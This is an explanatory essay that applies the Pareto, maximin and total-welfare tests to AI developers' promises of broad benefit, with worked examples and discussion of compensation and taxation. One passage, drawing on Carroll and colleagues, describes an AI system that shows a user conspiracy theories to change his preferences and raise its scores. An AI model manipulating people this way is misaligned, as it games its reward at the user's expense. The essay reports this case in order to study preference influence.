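# Judging whether AI is good for everyone: the Pareto, maximin and total-welfare tests

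## Three meanings of "good for everyone"

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) commonly promise that it will benefit everyone. Economists and moral philosophers have at least three established ways of judging whether a change is good for a group, which can give opposite results for the same change. A change passes the Pareto test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it leaves someone better off and no one worse off. The maximin test ranks one outcome above another if its worst-off person is better off. The total-welfare test ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, meaning how well their lives go on whatever measure the assessor has chosen. A promise to benefit everyone could be a promise to pass any of these tests, so anyone checking it has to know which one is meant.

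### What the developers promise

The best-known wording comes from OpenAI, whose non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) "benefits all of humanity". This could mean that every person benefits, in which case a single loser would break the promise. It could also mean that humanity benefits as a whole, as a country benefits from a new railway although some carters lose their trade, and then the promise might be kept even if a great many people lost out.

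OpenAI's longer statements leave open which meaning it intends. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that "most people" could live more meaningful lives, which is a claim about a majority. He also wants a future where "everyone can have an excellent life", which sets a minimum for every person, and believes that AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole", which is a claim about a net sum. He foresees periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, but does not say whether the people who lose empowerment are the ones who gain resilience. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published on 3 June, repeats the line about an excellent life and also states a belief that "society as a whole will benefit".

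Five days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) published a fuller plan, *Built for broad benefit*. They want to distribute the benefits of AI "as widely as possible" and to give everyone "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity. A person can have an opportunity and still end up worse off. They compare AI to the electrification of rural America, and concede that the benefits of electrification reached people unevenly. Yet the figures they cite for the twentieth century are a rise of about 23 years in the average lifespan and of about 50 per cent in average income. These averages are evidence for the total-welfare test, but they cannot show whether anyone became worse off.

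The next day's update of OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) returned to the wording that advanced AI "benefits everyone". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, then gave its core belief as AI that should "maximize human empowerment". This is a different promise, since maximising requires a quantity, and the phrase includes no method for adding one person's empowerment to another's and no rule against raising the total while some people's share of it falls.

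Other large developers use a similar mixture of wordings. Google DeepMind is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone" and also hopes to "improve billions of people's lives". In a world of about eight billion people, it could achieve the second aim while a large minority lost. Its mission, as stated in *Finding humour in AI*, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Its parent company, Google, is more definite in its *AI Principles*, where it undertakes to deploy AI where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". This wording is the closest of these to the total-welfare test because it weighs gains against losses regardless of who has them, although "substantially" requires a surplus of unstated size.

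*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, gives the company's mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". A world could make that transition safely and still have winners and losers, so the mission has little to do with distribution. Other Anthropic documents address distribution more directly, but less consistently. *Making AI systems you can rely on* states that staff aim to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which sounds like a goal for total welfare. *Shape how AI meets the world*, which is addressed to job applicants, states that the company wants powerful AI to go well "for everyone", which sounds like a promise to each person.

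The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, promotes the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which include an older formula similar to the developers'. This shared-benefit principle is that AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Taken literally, this means maximising the number of people who benefit, which is none of the three tests. It ranks a trivial gain for 51 people above a large gain for 50, and it doesn't account for losses.

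*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) quotes researchers who interpreted the principle differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wanted AI to make "all of us wealthier and healthier", which is if anything stricter than the Pareto test, because everyone has to gain. Susan Craw, an AI researcher, applied the principle to AI technologies as a whole, so that no single product has to benefit many people. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that the principle implies consequentialism, the view that results alone make an act right or wrong, which might permit severe harm to a small group if overall happiness went up. His objection applies to the total-welfare test in particular. Maximin also judges by results, but it rejects any trade that pushes the small group below the level of whoever was worst off before.

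### The tests in symbols

Number the people from 1 to *n* and write an outcome as a list of welfare levels, x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so that xᵢ is the welfare of person *i*. Each place in the list belongs to the same person in every outcome. The baseline b = (b₁, …, bₙ) is the state of affairs with which the assessor compares an AI outcome, for example the past or the world without the AI. (Choosing the baseline and the measure of welfare is a problem of its own; here both are simply given.) Then:

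- x is a **Pareto improvement** on b if xᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every person *i*, and xᵢ > bᵢ for at least one.
- **Maximin** ranks x above y if min(x₁, …, xₙ) > min(y₁, …, yₙ).
- **Total welfare** ranks x above y if x₁ + … + xₙ > y₁ + … + yₙ.

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, gives equivalent definitions for search engines and recommender systems, where xᵢ is how well the system serves user *i*. With a fixed population, the average and the total always produce the same ranking, because every total is divided by the same *n*. Diaz traces maximin to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their place in society would rationally choose the society whose worst place was best.

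Maximin as defined above cannot separate two outcomes with the same minimum. Diaz compares (1, 0.9, 0.1) with (1, 0.8, 0.1). The second user does better in the first list and no one does worse, yet the two lists tie under maximin. Such ties are not rare in practice. In a 2021 competition for search systems, 83 per cent of the entries tied when Diaz judged each by its worst query, because most systems fail completely on at least one query.

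Leximin, which Diaz credits to the economist Amartya Sen, removes the weakness. It sorts each list from lowest to highest and compares the lowest entries. If they differ, the outcome with the higher entry wins, as under maximin. If they are equal, it compares the second lowest, then the third, and so on until two entries differ. In symbols, let x′ and y′ be the sorted lists; leximin ranks x above y if x′ₖ > y′ₖ at the first position *k* where the two lists differ. Two outcomes tie only if their sorted lists are identical.

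### Five people and four outcomes

Suppose five people have welfare ranging from 2 to 10 at the baseline, B, and AI might change their lives in one of three ways. Each outcome is named after the rule it suits best: P for Pareto, M for maximin and S for sum.

| Outcome | Welfare of persons 1 to 5 | Lowest level | Total | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 30 | (baseline) |
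| P | 2, 4, 6, 8, 13 | 2 | 33 | one gains, none lose |
| M | 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 4 | 29 | two gain, two lose |
| S | 1, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 1 | 43 | four gain, one loses |

Only P is a Pareto improvement on B. All of its gain goes to person 5, who was already the best off, and the Pareto test allows that. In M, persons 1 and 2 gain three units between them, while persons 4 and 5 lose two each. In S, four people gain 14 units in total, and person 1, who started with the least, loses one.

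Maximin ranks M first, then B and P tied, then S. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of P, because B and P match in their four lowest places and P is higher in the fifth, so its order is M, P, B, S. Total welfare gives the order S, P, B, M, with maximin's best outcome last and its worst first. Moving from S to M gives person 1 three more units and takes a total of 17 from the other four, so total welfare falls by 14. Under maximin the move is still an improvement, and it would remain one even if the other four lost much more, as long as everyone ended above 1.

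Taken literally, the Asilomar principle would rank the changes by how many people gain. S would come first with four, M second with two and P last with one, even though P is the only change that harms nobody. S is also a small example of what worried Lin, with person 1 as the group that loses.

These numbers were chosen to make the rules disagree, but the rules can also disagree on real measurements. When Diaz ranked search and recommendation systems first by their average and then by leximin, one system fell from 6th place to 36th and another rose from 31st to 9th. Many others moved only a little, so the choice of rule does not always matter.

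### Where the tests agree and where they part

A Pareto improvement always raises the total and never lowers the minimum. If x is a Pareto improvement on b, every difference xᵢ − bᵢ is zero or positive and at least one is positive, so the differences add up to more than zero and the total rises. Whoever is worst off in x has at least as much as that same person had in b, which was at least the minimum in b, so the minimum cannot fall, though it can stay the same, as it does in P. A fall in either the total or the minimum therefore proves that somebody lost, even if the assessor does not know who. The total falls in M and the minimum falls in S, so somebody lost in each case.

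An outcome can pass both the maximin and total-welfare tests and still fail the Pareto test. For example, (3, 4, 6, 7, 13) has a higher minimum and a higher total (33) than B, but person 4 drops from 8 to 7.

The Pareto test compares each person's welfare only with that same person's welfare at the baseline. Maximin and total welfare both require interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that one person's level, gain or loss is larger than another's. An assessor who declines to make such judgements avoids much controversy but can rank far fewer pairs of outcomes. The four outcomes here form six pairs, and the Pareto criterion ranks only one of them, P above B. In each of the other five pairs, one person does better in the first outcome and someone else does better in the second, so the criterion does not rank them. This is different from a tie, which is a judgement that two outcomes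 are equally good. Maximin, leximin and total welfare rank every pair, if ties count as rankings.

A second difference is whether it matters who has each level of welfare. Suppose AI reversed the baseline, so that person 1 had 10, person 2 had 8, and so on down to person 5 with 2. The total is still 30, the minimum is still 2, and the sorted list is the same, so the total, maximin and leximin tests all rank the two outcomes equally. These tests are anonymous, meaning that their results depend only on how many people have each level of welfare. The Pareto test against a baseline is not anonymous, and the reversal fails it because persons 4 and 5 are worse off. Those losses matter to the people who bear them, but a table of the income distribution before and after would not show them.

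### Passing a test and topping a ranking

An assessor can use each rule either to pass or fail one outcome against the baseline or to rank several possible outcomes and find the best. If only strict improvements on B count as passes, P alone passes the Pareto test, M alone passes maximin, M and P pass leximin, and P and S pass on total welfare. P therefore passes three of the four tests, but none of maximin, leximin and total welfare ranks it first. The Pareto criterion does very little to narrow the choice here, since it rules out only B, which is worse than P, and leaves P, M and S.

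Whether an outcome passes the test depends only on that outcome and the baseline, while its place in a ranking depends on what else is available. Without S, P would be the best outcome by total welfare, but it passes against B either way. An outcome can also rank first and fail the test. If M were the only change available, it would be the best available change by total welfare, but its total of 29 would still be lower than B's 30.

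The developers make both kinds of promise. "Benefits everyone" is a pass-fail claim, and checking it requires a baseline. "As widely as possible" and "maximize" are ranking claims. Checking them requires a list of what else OpenAI or Anthropic could have done, which is much harder to get. The "excellent life" that Altman wants for everyone is a fixed floor, which fits neither description because it involves no comparison with the past or with other plans. Only M would reach a floor of 4, and none of the four outcomes would reach a floor of 5, including P, in which nobody lost anything.

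## Setting the terms: which people, compared with what, measured how

The three tests take the baseline and people's welfare levels as given. Anyone applying them has to choose a baseline and a way to measure welfare, and decide which people to count and over what period. Any of these choices can make AI fail a test it would otherwise pass.

### Compared with what

Suppose a worker earned £50,000 a year before AI reached her trade, and earns £52,000 now. Pay in her trade was rising anyway, and without AI she would now earn £55,000. She has gained £2,000 a year compared with the past and lost £3,000 a year compared with the world without AI. If AI affected no one else, it would pass the Pareto test on the first baseline and fail on the second.

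A comparison with the past shows whether people live better than they did, but it mixes AI's effects with those of everything else that happened in the meantime. Altman and Pachocki face this problem when they compare AI with electrification and cite the twentieth-century rises in lifespan and income. A comparison with a world without AI isolates what AI did, which is closer to what a promise about its benefits means. But nobody observes that world, so the assessor has to estimate it.

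A third possible baseline is a better policy that was feasible with the same AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) gives a reason to consider it. A system that replaces workers can reduce their security and bargaining power if a few people own it and nobody protects the workers' incomes. The same system could improve many lives if it came with broad ownership, retraining and shorter hours. On this view, an assessor has to judge the AI together with the institutions around it.

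Adding a colleague, whose job would have gone badly without AI, shows how the baseline affects the other two tests.

| State of affairs | Worker | Colleague | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Now, without AI | 55 | 42 | 42 | 97 |
| Now, with AI | 52 | 47 | 47 | 99 |
| Now, with AI and a better policy | 56 | 48 | 48 | 104 |

Compared with the past, AI fails the maximin and total-welfare tests. Compared with the world without AI, it passes both. It fails the Pareto test either way, but the loser is the colleague on the first baseline and the worker on the second, which matters for deciding whom to compensate. Compared with the better policy, AI fails all three tests because both people lose. That policy would have been a Pareto improvement on the world without AI, so the fault lies in how people introduced the technology. Few real policies would pass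 against this baseline, because someone can usually think of a better one.

"Without AI" can mean that one person does without it or that everyone does. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses the first meaning. It defines "uplift" as a result in which every type of person can expect to do better with an algorithm than by doing the task alone, and considers this alongside summed welfare. The worker could enjoy uplift and still be worse off than if nobody had AI. With AI, she earns 52. If she gave it up while her competitors kept it, she might earn only 40, so the tool is worth 12 to her. But she would have earned 55 if none of them had it.

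### Which people, and for how long

Uplift also leaves out people who never use the algorithm. Such people are central to what Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls social alignment, which requires an AI system's goals to take account of everyone the system affects, not only its operator. The paper points out that the result depends on how large a group the assessor considers. In its example, two corporations' AI systems compete for the same market, and one system may serve its own company's workers, shareholders and suppliers well at the expense of the other company. An assessor who counts only the first company's people finds no losers, but counting the whole country reveals some, and perhaps also many consumers who gain.

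Counting more people affects the three tests differently. If AI has made anyone in the original group worse off, it fails the Pareto test no matter who else is counted. The total-welfare verdict can change in either direction, because the added people may gain or lose more than the original group. The maximin verdict can also change in either direction if one of the added people is poorer than anyone counted before.

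The period also matters. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community choosing whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries, after which it may be much worse. An assessor using total welfare would favour depletion if they counted only those two centuries, but might well reject it if they also counted later effects.

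In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks whether the interests of people not yet born should count when developers decide what AI should serve. They could count indirectly, because living people care about their descendants, but he notes that this concern probably weakens for people in the distant future. He therefore thinks it better to hold that future people matter in their own right.

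### People who would not otherwise exist

If future people do count, the Pareto test faces the non-identity problem. Parfit introduced it with two cases. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. We can assume the same people would have existed whether or not he checked, so his choice was worse for them. In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy over a safe one. Living standards are somewhat higher for two centuries, and then a similar catastrophe follows.

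The cases are similar, except that the energy policy also changes who exists. A child conceived a few months later would grow from different cells and be a different child. A large policy alters the details of people's lives, so some marry different partners and many more conceive at different times. Even the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television end an hour early, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. These differences spread with each generation, and Parfit thought it plausible that after two centuries nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The victims of the catastrophe would never have lived under the safe policy. If their lives are worth living on the whole, the risky policy was not worse for them or for anyone else.

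AI presumably also changes who is born if it changes where people work, whom they meet and how they spend their evenings. A later person *i* then has a level xᵢ with the AI but no level bᵢ at the baseline, so the Pareto test has nothing to compare. An assessor could leave such people out, but then the test would cover fewer people each decade and eventually none. Depletion could even pass, because the people who exist either way gain a little and those who suffer later are left out.

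Another option is to score non-existence as zero. Everyone with a life worth living would then count as a beneficiary of whatever policy led to their existence, however badly it treated them. Parfit left open whether bringing someone into existence can benefit them. But if it can, consistency seems to require counting the people who would have lived under the other policy as losers. Any policy that changes who exists would then fail.

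Parfit responded by giving up the person-by-person comparison. He proposed that, if the same number of people will live either way, a choice has a bad effect when the people who result from it have worse lives than those who would have lived otherwise. He supported this with an example of two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. One would treat women during pregnancy for a condition that would otherwise handicap the child. The other would advise women with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving. Either would result in 1,000 children a year without the handicap instead of 1,000 with it. Only the first would make any particular child better off, yet Parfit was inclined to think them equally worthwhile. He admitted that some people he knew did not share this intuition.

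The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes several other replies. Some philosophers accept that these choices are not wrong. Others argue that a choice can harm or wrong someone without making that person worse off than they would have been. An assessor who accepts the second kind of reply can count harms to later people, but is no longer applying the Pareto test as defined.

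Maximin and total welfare can compare outcomes that contain different people, as long as the number of people stays the same, because both tests are anonymous, meaning that they use only the list of welfare levels and ignore who has which level. If the number changes, the average and the total can disagree, which is a problem for population ethics. The Pareto test compares each person's welfare across outcomes, so a Pareto verdict on AI is clearest when it covers a specified group that exists under both, such as everyone alive on a given date. The assessor can then compare the welfare levels of later generations separately, without claiming that any particular person gained or lost.

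### Measured how

Income is the easiest measure to collect, but critics usually object that it omits much of what people care about. Suppose AI lets the worker do her job in four days a week instead of five. By income she is still 3 worse off than she would have been without AI. If she values the free day at more than 3, she is better off overall, and the Pareto verdict on her case reverses. Income can also overstate how well people are doing, as when AI raises output and incomes while people lose security or control over their work.

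Life satisfaction covers more, because people take everything into account when they answer, including free time. But Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that the wording and order of survey questions systematically shift the answers, and conclude that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences. Expectations also affect the answers, since someone who has stopped hoping for much may report being content.

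Economists often use preference satisfaction instead, and infer people's preferences from their choices. Gabriel has three main objections to using these revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, for example because of ignorance or addiction. Some preferences are malicious, or concern how other people should live. And people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen writes that a person with little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone more fortunate. One remedy is to use the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, but the assessor can't observe these, and Gabriel adds that a fully informed person may still want to do harm.

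These measures can disagree. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised experiment before the 2018 US elections in which people who lost access to Facebook reported higher well-being. They had been choosing to use Facebook before the experiment, so losing it made them worse off if we judge by their choices, but better off if we judge by their reports.

Sen's capability approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. An assessor would look at health, education, shelter, autonomy and relationships, regardless of what people say about them. Gabriel sees much merit in an objective measure of this kind, partly because people disagree less about the core elements of a good life than about what it is rational to want. The main objection is that someone has to choose the list and weight the items. If AI improves a patient's health but reduces her autonomy, she is better off on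 some weightings and worse off on others. The weights therefore matter even for the Pareto test, which depends only on whether each person is better or worse off.

### When AI changes what people want

Measures based on preferences have a further problem, which is that the AI being assessed may change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first and would score each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at +100. If the system shows him three, and he scores each as he feels at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. The same three showings are worth −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his new ones. A system that maximises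 the total of the scores he gives at the time will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

The scores alone cannot determine which Bob's preferences should decide, even though the original Bob's may seem the obvious choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. If the system were giving Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved, many people would side with the later Bob.

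Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing among a person's changing preferences and find fault with all of them. Judging everything by the original preferences can lock people into views they would otherwise have outgrown, or make them miserable, as with a man who most wants to be a poet but would hate being one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that systems closely fitted to people's past preferences become misaligned as society changes. Judging by the final preferences leaves the AI free to manipulate them. A compromise is to use the preferences people would have developed without the AI, but this gives a tutor or therapy chatbot no credit for improving on them.

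One of the eight rules, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is a Pareto test among the possible selves of a single person. Let θ stand for one possible set of preferences, and let EU_θ(π) be the expected value of AI policy π by those preferences. The policy is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(no action) for every θ the person could come to have.

The rule selects an acceptable policy for which no other acceptable policy is better for some selves and worse for none. It protects every self from harm, but it is very cautious. In Bob's case the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, because any showing is bad by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues concede that this may happen in many settings, and that "no action" can be hard to define in practice, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

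Kanwal and Tran think the rule would recommend inaction too often to be useful, since AI that people use regularly will influence them anyway. They would allow influence within limits, including a requirement that the person endorses the course of events in retrospect. The converted Bob would probably endorse his conversion, so this requirement is not enough by itself, and they also limit manipulation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* recommends, more practically, that assessors use independent measures of well-being, which they need more as an AI system becomes more able to shape preferences and its usage figures show less about welfare.

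### The comparisons each test needs

Even with an agreed measure, an assessor may not be able to compare one person's score with another's. The three tests differ in how much they depend on such comparisons.

| Test | Comparison needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Each person's own better or worse | Is Ann better off than she would have been? |
| Maximin and leximin | Levels between people | Is Ann worse off than Ben? |
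| Total welfare | Gains and losses between people | Is Ann's gain larger than Ben's loss? |

Changing the units for one person's welfare can reverse the result of the total-welfare test. In the five-person example, the move from B (2, 4, 6, 8, 10) to S (1, 6, 9, 12, 15) raised total welfare from 30 to 43, although person 1 lost one unit. If person 1's welfare is instead measured in units one-twentieth the size, her level falls from 40 to 20. With everyone else's numbers unchanged, the total now falls from 68 to 62, so S fails the test. The Pareto verdict stays the same, because person 1 still loses and the other four still gain.

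Person 1's life is the same under both scales, and both rank her outcomes in the same order, so her choices alone cannot show which scale is right. Picking one means judging how much her loss matters compared with the others' gains. The maximin result also changes. Person 2 now has the lowest level instead of person 1, and that level rises from 4 to 6, so S passes.

The total-welfare test doesn't require comparing people's welfare levels. Adding 10 to both of person 1's original numbers changes them to 12 and 11, so she is again no longer the worst off and the maximin verdict reverses. But she still loses one unit, so the total still rises by 13.

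Maximin doesn't require comparing gains and losses. Replacing everyone's number with its square root keeps all the levels in the same order, so it can't change any maximin verdict, but it can change which outcome has the higher total. Outcome M (4, 5, 6, 6, 8) had a lower total than B, 29 against 30, but the square roots add up to about 11.96 for M and 11.85 for B. The choice of scale matters in practice for anyone who uses income as the measure. Korinek and Balwit point out that adding up consumption treats each extra unit as worth the same to everyone, which ignores distribution. If an extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, M could be the better outcome.

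The table gives the minimum each test needs, but some economists doubt that the last two kinds of comparison can be separated. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, anyone who can compare people's welfare levels in general can also compare their gains and losses. If that is right, an assessor who uses maximin cannot reject the total-welfare test on the grounds that different people's gains and losses cannot be compared.

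## The Pareto test: does anyone lose, and can losers be compensated?

The main argument for the Pareto test is that an assessor never has to decide whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss. Most people can accept that a change is an improvement if some people gain and nobody loses, however much they disagree about such trade-offs. A second argument is that if an outcome passes the test, nobody can complain that AI has left them worse off than at the baseline. In the five-person example, person 1 could make that complaint about outcome S, and persons 4 and 5 could make it about M, but nobody could make it about P.

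The usual objection to the Pareto test is that a change fails if even one person loses slightly, however much everyone else gains. If an AI system found a cure for a common cancer, the owner of a clinic that treats it might lose money, and the cure would fail the test. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, note that an entrepreneur generally loses when a rival's innovation beats hers. They conclude that clear Pareto improvements are "very difficult to find" if one considers every person. They therefore compare broad groups, such as workers and entrepreneurs, and suggest safety nets for individuals who lose out. This makes the test easier to pass, but a change that benefits workers as a group can then pass even if many of them lose.

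The test also protects whatever people have at the baseline, even things they should never have had. The abolition of slavery failed it, because slaveholders lost. An AI tool that caught tax evaders would fail it too. An assessor could choose a baseline in which nobody holds anything unjustly, but that requires deciding who is entitled to what, and the test was attractive because it avoided such decisions.

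Finally, a change can pass the Pareto test even if all the gains go to the richest person, as they do in P. People may reject such a change even though it makes them no worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players often turn down a share they think unfair, even though accepting it would make them better off.

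A pass on the Pareto test is more informative than a fail. It shows that nobody lost, though not that the gains were fair. A fail could mean anything from one trivial loss to a disaster, so the assessor still has to find out how large the losses were and whether the winners could compensate the losers.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. Suppose an AI translation service replaces 20 translators and cuts costs for 1,000 customers. The assessor first finds the smallest yearly payment that would leave each translator as well off as she would have been without the AI. If this is £15,000, the translators need £300,000 a year in total. The assessor then finds the most each customer would pay a year to keep the service. If this is £400,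 the customers could pay £400,000 in total. They could compensate the translators and still be £100,000 better off, so the service passes.

If each customer paid £300, the translators would be back where they started and each customer would still be £100 ahead, so the service and the payments together would be a Pareto improvement. If nobody pays, each translator is £15,000 a year worse off. The service then fails the Pareto test but still passes the compensation test, which requires only that the customers could compensate the translators. Korinek and Stiglitz make the same point in a footnote, saying that even if winners could compensate losers, social welfare is not necessarily higher when they don't.

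Defenders of the compensation test sometimes reply that most people will win more often than they lose over many such changes. This is less convincing if AI repeatedly harms the same workers. The test also measures gains by what people would pay, so it gives richer people more influence. One remedy is to weight gains by how much people need them, but that requires the comparisons between people that the Pareto test avoids.

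### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, live on bread and fish. Each basket of bread adds 2 to Ann's welfare and each basket of fish adds 1. For Ben, bread adds 1 and fish adds 2. Without AI, they have six baskets of bread and three of fish, and Ben owns most of the food. With AI, they have three baskets of bread and six of fish, and Ann owns most of the food.

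| State of affairs | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 bread | 4 bread, 3 fish | 4 | 10 |
| With AI | 3 bread, 4 fish | 2 fish | 10 | 4 |
| With AI, if Ann paid Ben | 3 bread | 6 fish | 6 | 12 |
| Without AI, if Ben paid Ann | 6 bread | 3 fish | 12 | 6 |

Introducing AI helps Ann and harms Ben. Ann could give Ben her four baskets of fish, and both would then be better off than they were without AI, so introducing AI passes the test. If they already have AI and give it up, Ben gains and Ann loses. Ben could give Ann his four baskets of bread, and both would then be better off than they were with AI, so giving it up also passes. Both changes pass because AI changes which goods the winner can give, and in each case the winner holds goods that the loser values more.

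Scitovsky's remedy requires that a change passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Neither introducing AI nor giving it up meets that condition here, so the stricter test doesn't settle which is better. This problem can arise only if a change alters what people produce or how they value it, so it is a minor worry for a single translation service and a more serious one for AI as a whole.

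### When everyone could gain from AI

Korinek and Stiglitz examine when compensation is possible. They start from an ideal world in which people could have bought insurance against AI before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. The winners would then pay the losers, and everybody would gain. Nobody sells such insurance, partly because it is hard to write contracts about technology that hasn't been invented. Another obstacle is that the natural sellers would be the future winners, who would know more about the technology than the buyers. It is also too late to start, because once AI is a real possibility, workers would have to pay a large premium, which is itself a loss.

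They conclude that compensating people who lose from AI brings the economy closer to the outcome of a complete insurance market, so compensation should not count as interference with an efficient market. This is a good argument for compensation, but it may not persuade the winners, because they already know that they have won.

Their second case is a world without this insurance, in which markets otherwise work well and governments can transfer money at no cost. Any technology that lets the economy produce more could then leave everyone better off, but workers may still lose if the transfers don't happen. Korinek and Stiglitz describe Luddism, the movement against textile machinery in England in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, as a rational response by workers who lost from automation and received too little compensation.

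In practice, transfers have a cost, for example because taxes can discourage work and investment. The translators need £300,000 and the customers can afford £400,000, so full compensation is possible only if no more than a quarter of the money is lost in the transfer. If a third is lost, the translators receive at most about £267,000, and somebody has to lose. The service would still pass the compensation test if the assessor ignored the cost of transfers, but no available transfer could make it a Pareto improvement.

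Korinek and Stiglitz think governments have options beyond taxes and transfers. Patent law, competition policy and public education also affect who gains from a technology, and a government that can change all of these is more likely to find a combination that leaves nobody worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz cannot be sure, however, that such a combination exists.

If markets work badly, a technology that raises productive capacity can make it impossible to keep everyone as well off as before, even if transfers cost nothing to carry out. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is the improvement in farming in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Food prices collapsed, and farm incomes fell with them. Many farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, and they bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as an interpretation of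 the Great Depression, though there are many others, and add that it does not necessarily describe AI.

A similar problem can arise when private firms choose what to invent, because an invention can profit its owner while reducing the total available to share. They give high-frequency trading as an example, but think most AI innovations probably don't have this effect.

### Why taxes on scarce factors matter

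Whether compensation is affordable depends partly on what governments can tax. Korinek and Stiglitz study a model in which machines do exactly the same work as people. Firms combine capital K with human labour H and machine labour M to produce output

Y = F(K, H + M),

and doubling all the inputs doubles the output. In a competitive market, each unit of labour earns F_L, the extra output from one more unit of labour, and each unit of capital earns F_K. These payments use up all the output:

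(H + M)F_L + K·F_K = F.

Adding a unit of machine labour raises output by F_L, which is exactly what the new unit earns. The changes in everyone else's income must therefore cancel out:

(H + M)F_LL + K·F_KL = 0.

The first term is negative, because more labour lowers wages. The second is positive and the same size, because capital becomes scarcer relative to labour and earns more.

For example, suppose output is the square root of capital times labour, and there are 100 units of capital and 100 workers. The workers and the owners of capital earn 50 each. Adding 21 machines that each do the work of one worker raises output from 100 to 110, of which workers earn about 45.5, owners of capital 55 and owners of the machines 9.5. The workers lose 4.5, while the owners of capital gain 5 without doing anything to earn it. A tax that moved 4.5 from the owners of capital to the workers would leave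 both groups at least as well off as before.

This tax would not reduce the amount of existing capital, because its owners have already built it. But a tax on new capital would discourage investment, and Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that it is difficult to tell old capital from new.

In the long run people can build more capital as well as more machines, and in the simplest version of the model human wages then stay the same. But if production also depends on land or another resource in fixed supply, that resource eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the owners of the resource collect the gains. Scarce land can also hurt workers as consumers, for example if richer people outbid them for housing near city centres.

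The fixed supply that enriches landowners also makes land a good thing to tax, because landowners can't respond by supplying less of it. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that worker-replacing AI can be a Pareto improvement as long as governments can tax the returns on resources in fixed supply without distorting the economy. These taxes would matter more if other revenue fell. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) warn that AI capable of nearly all economically valuable work may gradually erode the two main tax bases of modern states, labour income and human consumption.

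All these schemes need a government with authority over both the winners and the losers. *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz, 2021) points out that the winners may live in one country and the losers in another. AI could reduce the value of the cheap labour and natural resources that many developing countries sell, making whole countries poorer. A Pareto improvement would then require payments across borders, which are currently voluntary and limited. A company that promises to benefit all of humanity therefore can't keep that promise by relying on domestic welfare states.

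### Changing the technology instead

Governments could also try to prevent losses by influencing which technologies firms develop. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) imagine a planner who chooses an economy's technology. If she can transfer money freely, she chooses whichever technology produces the most and then divides the output. If she can't make transfers, people have to live on what their labour and capital earn, so she accepts lower output to raise the earnings of poorer people.

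Suppose a worker would earn 30 and an owner of capital 60 without AI. With one kind of AI they would earn 20 and 100, and with another they would earn 35 and 75. The first kind produces more, so if transferring income cost nothing, a planner could give the worker 40 and the owner 80, and both would do better than with the second kind or without AI. Without transfers, the first kind fails the Pareto test against the world without AI because the worker loses, while the second passes because both gain.

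The planner in the model maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, so her choice can leave some people worse off. Even a technology that helps workers in general may harm some of them. A navigation system, one of the paper's examples, lets people with little knowledge of an area work as drivers, but it may well reduce the pay of drivers who spent years learning the streets.

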